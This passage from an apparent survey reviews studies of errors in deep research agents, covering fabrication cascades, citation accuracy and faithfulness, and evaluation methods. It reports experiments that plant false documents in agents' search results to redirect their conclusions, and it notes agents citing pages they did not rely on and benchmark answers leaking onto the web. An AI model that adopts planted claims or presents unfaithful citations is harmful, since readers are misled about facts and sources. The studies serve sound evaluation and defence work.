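| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
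| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Salesforce had the best overall accuracy, 40 percent, because abstaining was the right response to half the queries. But it abstained equally often on both halves, so its abstentions didn't indicate whether an answer existed. Zhan and colleagues credit OpenAI and Perplexity with distinguishing the two kinds of query. The counts don't support this for Perplexity, which abstained more often when there was an answer. OpenAI and Qwen did better, but with 25 queries in each group, their differences could be due to chance.

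### Early errors and the "domino effect"

Zhan and colleagues counted under 2 percent of planned actions in deep research as based on an earlier fabrication, although they describe errors there as a "domino effect", in which an early fabrication sets off a chain of others. In the first version of their paper, the figure for Gemini, which they single out for this error, is about 1.7 percent.

The two findings measure different things. The 2 percent is a share of all planned actions, while the domino analysis covers only errors and links two if the later follows from the earlier. It includes links between claims, so if the plant agent writes "600 employees" in its notes and again in its report, the analysis can link the two even if no search depended on the figure. An agent may therefore often repeat false claims in its text but base few of its actions on them.

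The domino analysis covers only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other agents didn't show enough of their intermediate work. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. An error has to come before any error it leads to, so these source errors would tend to fall early even if early errors were no more harmful than later ones. Suppose errors fall evenly across a run and we pair them at random, calling the earlier one in each pair the source. Both errors miss the first third with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, so the source falls in the first third 5/9 of the time, or about 56 percent. If we instead grouped errors in threes, with the earliest as the source of the other two, the figure would be about 70 percent.

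Salesforce's agent differed, making over 40 percent of its errors in the last third. This pattern hardly changed when the researchers replaced its model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 on a sample of 20 queries, which suggests that the agent's design matters as well as its model.

The researchers also had a language model look for the earliest uncorrected error behind each wrong short answer. For most agents, this was usually a fabrication in an intermediate summary. This is better evidence that errors during a run affect the answer, though it depends on the model's judgement. The researchers did not correct the error and continue the run to see whether the answer changed.

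The paper also reports that agents rely more on early evidence, using far fewer passages from later searches even though those searches returned more relevant pages. In the test of Salesforce's agent with two models, about 39 percent of the evidence it used came from the first third of the run, while even use would have given 33 percent. Some imbalance is natural, since early searches often establish the basic facts and later ones check details. Xiao and Yu's experiment is stronger evidence that position itself matters, because it changed the order of results but kept the documents the same.

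Another finding is that agents prefer repeated evidence. The clusters Gemini used had 4.0 passages on average, compared with 2.5 for those it ignored. The paper's current version compares clusters of nearly equal relevance and still finds that agents ignored small ones more often. But it counts a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, which favours large clusters. If an agent had no preference for repetition and used each passage with a 20 percent chance, it would use 20 percent of single-passage clusters and 59 percent of those with four passages. A real preference would still matter to users, because many pages can repeat one press release while only one page reports the audit that contradicts it.

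### One misleading document

An error can also enter the chain when the agent correctly reads a false page. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added such pages to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model invent a false conclusion and write documents to support it. One set of documents described a keyword in the chemistry program Gaussian that supposedly solved a problem with simulating electric fields, improved accuracy by at least 17.3 percent, and had been adopted by 92 percent of research groups.

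With no planted document, no report adopted the false conclusion, which is unsurprising given how specific the inventions were. With one document, 54.7 percent of reports adopted it on average, and the rate peaked at 61.0 percent with three. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it just quoted or rejected it.

The models could recognise the documents as false. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading, and those five included the three models that ran the agents. The agents had a different task, which was to answer a question rather than check a document.

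The format of the documents mattered more than their position in the search results. Reports adopted the conclusion in 61.0 percent of cases when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5 percent when they looked like social media posts. Moving the documents from the front of the results to the back changed the rate by less than two percentage points. This small effect of position differs from Xiao and Yu's result, perhaps because their first document competed directly with another that gave a different answer.

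The time at which the documents appeared had the largest effect.

| When up to three documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches, if relevant to the query | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search results before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees a false document early has time to find evidence that contradicts or displaces it. The comparison between the first and last rows supports this best, because the researchers inserted the documents directly in both conditions. In the middle condition, an agent whose queries didn't match the documents might never have retrieved them.

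These results complicate the idea that early errors do the most damage. However, later searches may lead the agent to stop considering a false page, while a false note that the agent wrote itself can stay in its context and shape those searches.

The team also tested Gemini's commercial agent, which adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The researchers couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a web page.

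*FORGE* (2026) tracked planted claims through the stages of the agent gpt-researcher on 25 queries. After attackers inserted one document, 21.7 percent of the agent's later sub-questions matched the document's claims, as did 19.5 percent of the notes it used to write the report. Both rates were near zero without the document. The first figure is over ten times DeepHalluBench's rate for actions based on earlier fabrications, but DeepHalluBench counts errors that agents made themselves, while the attackers designed their document to redirect the research.

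### Finding and correcting the first error

An agent can recover by looking for evidence against its current answer, but it also has to weigh that evidence well. Xiao and Yu added an instruction to look for such evidence to the runs in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. Qwen3-Next opened contrary evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary evidence hardly more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

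Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which had adopted 60 to 76 percent of the false conclusions, depending on the model. Telling it to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it lowered the range to 37 to 57 percent. Adding a second agent to check the important claims in the finished report lowered it to 20 to 58 percent. Using both defences gave 15 to 62 percent, and Intern-S1-Pro did worse with both than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same results, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and accept it as confirmation.

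Correcting a finished run is easier if someone can locate the step where it first went wrong. *AgentHallu* defines this step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. If y is the run's answer, y* the right answer and y⁽ᵗ⁾ the answer after correcting step t and continuing from there, the responsible step is

the smallest t for which y ≠ y* and y⁽ᵗ⁾ = y*.

In the plant example, this would probably be step 1, where "plans to hire" became "has". Correcting only step 4 would leave the agent with the wrong employee count for the plant.

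The team asked 13 models to find the responsible step in the 443 traces that contained an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 41.1 percent, against 8.7 percent for random guessing. Gemini located 64.4 percent of reasoning errors and 45.1 percent of retrieval errors, a category that includes misrepresenting a source in a summary. Tool-use errors, such as omitting a necessary call or giving a tool the wrong input, were much harder to locate. The five commercial models found only 11.6 percent of them on average.

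Longer traces were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3 percent of traces with up to five steps and 23.9 percent of those with eleven or more. When it read each trace one step at a time and stopped at the first error, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7 to 42.7 percent, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary traces, because the team had removed cases on which four models all agreed. People also found the task difficult, as the annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9 percent of cases before discussing their disagreements.

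## Citations that do not support the sentences they are attached to

A citation in a finished report can fail the reader in four ways.

| Failure | In the plant example |
|---|---|
| The link is dead or invented | The link goes to a page that has gone offline or never existed. |
| The page is off topic | The link for "the plant employs 450" opens a page about the company's board. |
| The page is on topic but lacks the claim | The link opens an article about the plant that gives no number of employees. |
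| The page supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it | The model remembered the figure of 450 from training, then attached a page that happens to contain it. |

A reader who clicks a citation will soon notice a dead link or an off-topic page, but has to read a relevant page to discover that it lacks the claim. If the cited page does contain the claim, the reader can't tell from the page whether the model answered from memory.

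### Dead and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 links that ten models and agents had produced for 100 research questions. If a link didn't open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine's archive of old web pages. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must once have existed, and invented if it had none. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent were invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

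| System | Dead links | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The researchers conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with ordinary search do, 10.7 percent against 4.8 percent. But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini's produced almost three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent did better than the average for ordinary search. The researchers suggest that an agent may combine patterns from the addresses it has retrieved into a plausible new one, but they couldn't look inside the commercial systems to check.

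Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, although some errors push the rates up. If the archive never saved a real page and the page later went offline, the method counts its link as invented. Some "dead" links may also work for a person. When the team later opened 600 links of unclear status in a real browser, 89 percent led to a working page or one that only blocked automated visitors.

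The share of dead links also varies by subject. In a larger collection of 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare.

Newer agents seem to invent fewer sources. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven deep research agents searched for older papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein and extracted the measurements. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations in five runs each. But most of the data they extracted were wrong or incomplete. Accuracy was 37.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 39.9 percent for Opus 4.8.

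A citation can also point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, two LLM judges checked citations to real papers. One judged that 15.9 percent of the citations didn't support the claim, and the other judged that 10.6 percent didn't. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some claims that the full papers support.

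### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave 14 models web search and told each to write a report with citations in Markdown. They distinguished between dead links, off-topic pages and cited pages that lacked the claim.

A parser then turned each report into a tree of paragraphs, sentences and links. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so it gives the same result every time. It recognises several citation formats, including numbered references, footnotes and ordinary links, and pairs each sentence with its links. It applies a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that has no citation of its own.

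The system fetches each linked page and makes three checks on every pair of sentence and link:

- **Working link.** The page must open. A page that blocks automated visitors fails, as does a missing one.
- **Relevant content.** An LLM judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Factual support.** An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or lacks them, or if the judge is uncertain.

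The researchers adjusted the judge for factual support after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The table gives the share of queries for which each model produced valid citations, and the share of citations that passed each check.

| Model | Queries with valid citations | Working link | Relevant content | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
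| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
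| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited working links more than 94 percent of the time, but the cited pages supported the models' claims only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Almost none of GPT-5.4's links were dead, but 6 percent of its citations led to off-topic pages and 46 percent led to relevant pages that did not support the claim. These figures come from subtraction and assume that every page that supports a claim is also on topic.

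Several features of the method make the support scores look worse. If a four-sentence paragraph ends with a link that supports only the last sentence, the parser applies the link to all four and records one success and three failures. The judge also checks each link separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages and links to both, both citations fail because neither page supports the whole sentence.

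Judging a page from its first 5,000 characters could have a similar effect. The paper mentions this limit only for the relevance check, but if it also applied to the support check, that check would have missed facts further down the page. The paper also doesn't name the model used as the judge, which matters because *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ in how readily they accept a bad citation.

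The number of queries is also unclear. The paper describes 130, but a success rate of 83.3 percent isn't possible with 130 queries, because 108 successes would give 83.1 percent and 109 would give 83.8 percent. All the success rates are multiples of 1/30, so each model probably answered 30 queries, or a multiple of 30.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The links still worked and the pages were relevant at least 92 percent of the time, but the pages supported the sentences citing them less often.

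| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper gives the average fall as about 42 percent, but that figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus). Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell 79 percent and Opus 28 percent.

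The paper doesn't report how many citations these scores are based on, but a score of 78.6 percent requires at least 14, with 11 supported. If there were only 14, the true rate could be from about 50 to 95 percent. For GPT-5.4 at 150 calls, the smallest number of citations consistent with all three checks is 120. So even if the first sample had only 14 citations, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall, unless most of the citations came from a few unusual reports.

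Opus's decline is less certain. The smallest citation counts that fit its scores at 10, 50 and 70 calls are 39, 49 and 47. With 50 citations, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. The differences between neighbouring rows are therefore weak evidence of a decline, although chance would rarely produce such a steady one.

The results of the paper's main comparison and depth test also don't match well. In the main comparison, the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, apparently per query, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent. In the depth test, GPT-5.4 scored about 36 percent at 70 and 100 calls and 17 percent at 150. The choice of queries may therefore greatly affect the scores.

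Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They may be right, but an agent with more tool calls also writes a different report. It may make more specific claims, combine more pages in a sentence, or put fewer links in each paragraph, which would lower its score under the parser's rule. Its preference for early evidence could also contribute, if it cites later pages for facts it took from earlier ones. A better test would hold the claims constant and vary only the number of pages in the context window.

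### Where the link and the claim come apart

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source deep research systems. In each system, searcher agents shorten the retrieved pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. The team ran 20 tasks and, for each task, compared up to ten sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or if the agent had lost some of the citations the sentence needed.

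| System | Searcher's summaries | Researcher's notes | Orchestrator's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 62.0% | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a query together, while the other two systems summarise one page at a time. The low error rates for single pages suggest that agents are worse at keeping track of several sources. But the systems also use different models, and TrajectoryKit's is much smaller than the best ones in AI-Q and the third system.

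In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the mistakes in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of these were claims that the orchestrator's material didn't support. In the rest, the material supported the claim, but the orchestrator had relied on uncited notes or left out a citation. This split is approximate, because the team's automatic labels matched human labels for 38 of 50 sentences.

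### Checking every sentence against every source

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, compared every sentence in an answer with every source it listed. They recorded the results in two matrices, each with a row for every sentence and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence i cites source j and 0 otherwise. In the support matrix, Sᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports sentence i. Then

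citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Sᵢⱼ.

Accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the report includes. The next table combines the two matrices for a short report on the battery plant.

| Sentence | Company page | Local newspaper | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The plant employs 450 people." | cited | supports | |
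| "Production began in March 2022." | cited, supports | supports | supports |
| "The main line saves no energy." | | | cited, supports |
| "The plant cost $400 million." | | cited | |

Two of the four citations are correct, so accuracy is 50 percent. The report cites two of the five supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 40 percent. The sentence about employees is a misattribution, and the one about cost is a fabrication if the agent retrieved nothing else.

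The team asked public search assistants and deep research agents 303 questions in August 2025. About half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in several fields. The table gives results for the deep research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary search.

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
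|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy as 40 to 80 percent, but GPT-5 with search scored well below 40 percent. Their text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 percent instead of the correct 50.3.

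The figures for unsupported statements are harder to believe, and the table may contain a mistake. On average, a Perplexity report had about 30 statements and six citations, three or four of them accurate. But if only 2.5 percent of its relevant statements had support, there would be about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the team classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. For GPT-5 deep research and You.com ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100 percent, though the two measures have separate definitions.

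### Search finds the paper but not always the fact

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without web search on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An LLM judge looked for each source, read its full text, including PDF files, and recorded separately whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. One model correctly cited the paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as covering knowledge that changes over time, although the paper requires answers that don't change.

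The table gives failure rates on the research questions.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models cited the wrong reference only about 7 percent of the time, but their claims still often lacked support. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model may therefore have only a paper's title and abstract and guess the details. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic sources, which may explain part of the gap between them.

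The study's best-known figure is an average hallucination rate of about 30 percent for Opus 4.5 with search. The average combines the share of claims that failed in law, research and medicine with the share of programming responses that had at least one error.

### Google's AI Overviews

Agents sometimes do better. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above Google's search results. They split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and had a language model compare each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

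The researchers found that 11.0 percent of the claims lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0 percent of the claims and contradicted 2.7 percent. For another 1.4 percent, the pages disagreed with each other. One overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the mission would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate may be lower. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up about 14 percent of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. Weather forecasts are the clearest example, and only 48.2 percent of claims were supported in the climate category, which consists mostly of weather searches.

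### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Pages compared with each claim | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and link pairs in research reports | One linked page | 23–61% for the leading models |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations in answers by deep research agents and GPT-5 with search | One linked page | 21–69% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claims in answers to research questions, with search | The cited source | 30–52% |
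| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews | All cited pages together | 11% |

Whether a claim counts as supported depends heavily on how many pages it is compared with. An AI Overview cites a median of eight pages, and a claim passes if any of them supports it, even if the link beside the claim goes to a different page. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), many claims by chat assistants are supported by a different cited page from the one linked beside them. Another 14 to 53 percent of claims, depending on the assistant and setting, were supported only by a page that the assistant had found but not cited.

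*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) shows the same effect in a newer model. Models had to support clinical claims with exact quotes from the text they had read. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 37.1 percent of its claims. When a judge could also search the rest of the text the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1 percent. Most of the failures therefore came from missing or badly chosen quotes rather than invented claims.

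The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. Only 11 percent of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support, but 58 percent of the overviews that Xu and colleagues could check contained at least one such claim. Older results can look alarming for the same reason. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models weren't fully supported, but for GPT-4o with search, only about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

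The tasks also differ. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, where a claim is often a score or a date that appears in the first lines of a news story. Questions about research papers or law require details that may appear only deep in a long document. The grading differed too. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if the pages supported it in vaguer terms, whereas Onweller and colleagues rejected a claim if their judge was uncertain. We therefore can't conclude from these rates that Google's system cites more accurately than the research agents.

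### Pages the model did not rely on

Even a correct citation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between the correctness of a citation, which means that the page supports the statement, and its faithfulness. Let A be the set of documents the model retrieved. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if

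- a is in A,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on the model's writing s.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites a document that says the same. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model did not take the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The user can still check the fact, but the model might have written the same sentence if the document had given another answer, or it might have attached a document that merely mentions Berlin.

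Nobody can observe this directly from the text, so the researchers tested one consequence of it. If a model cites a document because of its content, a few stray words in another document shouldn't make the model cite that document. They tested Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, on questions from Natural Questions. After the model answered from five documents, they took a short phrase from its answer, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again.

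When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the document that contained the phrase 12 percent of the time for random documents, 57 percent for relevant documents it had not cited before, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. They subtracted how often the model cited the document without the added words:

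effect = P(cites the document | words added) − P(cites the document | no words added).

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

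For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the effect was 14.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, 14.8 on HAGRID, 9.1 on QAMPARI and 2.9 on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages. The paper summarises the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID but is too high for QAMPARI.

The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the added words, the model cited these documents somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases. Without them, the rate was 100 percent, because the researchers had chosen documents that the model cited. The high rate is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence in question, the effect of the added words was 11 to 20 percentage points.

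Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one was slightly worse on RAGTruth. The agents couldn't search during the test, so they might behave differently when they choose their own sources.

A moved citation doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Once the researchers add the words, the document contains part of the claim, so a model that has to cite the passages it was given might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check their cases by hand. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found more direct evidence by tracing the process inside a model. Whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

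Wallat and colleagues propose another test but didn't run it. A researcher would change the fact in the cited document, for instance from 450 employees to 500, and ask the question again. A model that relied on the document should now answer 500, or cite something else for 450. If it still answered 450 and cited the changed document, the citation would be both unfaithful and wrong.

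## How evaluations detect and count these errors

Evaluators mainly look for these errors by comparing the final answer with an answer key, checking the report's claims against sources, labeling the steps in the trace, or running the tools again and comparing the outputs. The same run can pass one test and fail another.

Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the announcement of the battery plant and the start of production. The right answer is three, because the company announced the plant in 2019 and production began in March 2022. An agent works it out like this:

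| Step | What the tool returns | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the company's page | "announced in 2019 and employs 300" | "The company announced the plant in 2019." |
| 2. Fetch a newspaper story | "The plant hired its first 50 workers in 2022." | "Production began in 2022." |
| 3. Calculate 2022 − 2019 | 3 | "Production began three years after the announcement." |

A plant can hire people long before it makes anything, so the story doesn't support step 2. The agent guessed and happened to be right. Its report contains all three sentences from the last column, with links to both pages.

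| Method | What the evaluator compares | Result for this run | Errors that can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the final answer | The answer and the answer key | Correct | Unsupported steps behind a right answer |
| Checking claims against sources | Each claim in the report and the pages | The pages support one claim of three | Mistakes that never reach the report |
| Labelling the trace | Each step and the observations before it | Step 2 misreads the story, and step 3 builds on the mistake | False statements on the pages themselves |
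| Re-running the tools | The recorded outputs and new ones | All three outputs match | Misreadings of a correct output |

### Scoring the final answer

GAIA and BrowseComp score final answers. GAIA's questions are practical and easy for people, but often take an agent several tool calls. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) describe GAIA's three levels as basic retrieval, reasoning over several steps, and harder analysis that combines tools. BrowseComp's questions require persistent browsing, but their answers are short and quick to mark.

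Strong agents now get most such questions right. In a test by Hsu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Benchmark answers can leak onto the web, where an agent may find them and score higher than it would by doing the research. Anthropic has corrected its BrowseComp result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this reason.

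A final score doesn't show whether the agent used what its tools returned. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned worked solutions to competition mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python tools and gave models the tools each problem was meant to need. GPT-5 answered 99.2 percent of the questions correctly but called a tool on only 3.9 percent. Claude 4.6 scored 98.4 percent and called a tool on 65.6 percent. Answering from memory is harmless in mathematics, but in a research report it can lead to an unfaithful citation.

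*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, sorts failed runs by what the agent did after the first tool error. In 48.6 percent of failed runs, the agent kept making many tool calls without recovering. In 26.7 percent, it stopped early or returned an invalid answer. Both count as a wrong answer, but a developer would need different remedies for them.

Runs that end in a correct answer also contain errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of three to seven agents that debated a question over several rounds. A language model that was not told the outcomes listed the errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly. It found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them, and an average of 2.4 per debate.

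Mistakes in using tools or evidence appeared in 39 percent of the correct debates and 38 percent of the failed ones. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 37 percent of the correct debates and 94 percent of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large differences, because the two sets were labelled with different prompts and the one for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. Some of the errors in correct debates were minor, such as accepting weak reasoning without much challenge. A benchmark that marks only final answers would still have given full credit to all 500 correct debates.

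### Checking claims against sources

An evaluator first decides which of a report's claims to check and which text to compare them with. Rules such as those in Onweller and colleagues' citation parser pair sentences with links, but checking only cited sentences misses claims without citations. The evaluator then decides how closely the text must match each claim.

The next table applies two standards to four claims about the plant. The lenient standard allows simple arithmetic and small differences in wording, while the strict one allows neither.

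| Claim in the report | Text on the page | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Production began in March 2022." | "Production began in March 2022." | Supported | Supported |
| "The plant employs 450 people." | "Around 450 people work at the site." | Supported | Not supported |
| "Output tripled between 2022 and 2024." | "Output was 2 million cells in 2022 and 6 million in 2024." | Supported | Not supported |
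| "The plant is the region's largest employer." | "The plant is one of the region's largest employers." | Not supported | Not supported |

The same report scores 75 percent on one standard and 25 percent on the other. The strict standard is stricter than the definition of support used here, because a careful reader could conclude from the page that output had tripled. The second claim is less clear, because some of the people at the site may work for contractors and the report leaves out the word "around".

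The measured error rate depends on whether evaluators count individual claims or whole sentences. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being supported by the retrieved text, the expected error rate per claim is 10 percent. But if each sentence contains three such claims and an evaluator fails any sentence with an unsupported claim, the expected rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

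Pages also change after a run. If the agent reads that the plant employs 450 people and the company later updates the page to 500, a checker that fetches the page again will reject an accurate claim. It can also accept a claim that the agent only guessed, if the publisher has since added that fact. Checking against the observations saved in the trace avoids both mistakes and is the right way to tell whether the agent misread something. Fetching the page again is useful for testing whether a reader who follows the link today can confirm the claim.

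### Errors made by the judge

Most evaluations leave the comparison to an LLM judge, and its mistakes affect the result in a predictable way. Let t be the true share of unsupported claims, d the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The share of claims it rejects is

r = t·d + (1 − t)·f.

Suppose d is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If 10 percent of an agent's claims lack support, the judge rejects 18 percent of them. If 40 percent lack support, it rejects 42 percent. The judge nearly doubles the first agent's error rate and hardly changes the second's, so the better agent looks closer to the worse one than it is. An evaluator who has measured d and f on claims with known labels can correct for this:

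t = (r − f) / (d − f).

For the first agent, this gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 10 percent. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as on the claims used to measure those rates.

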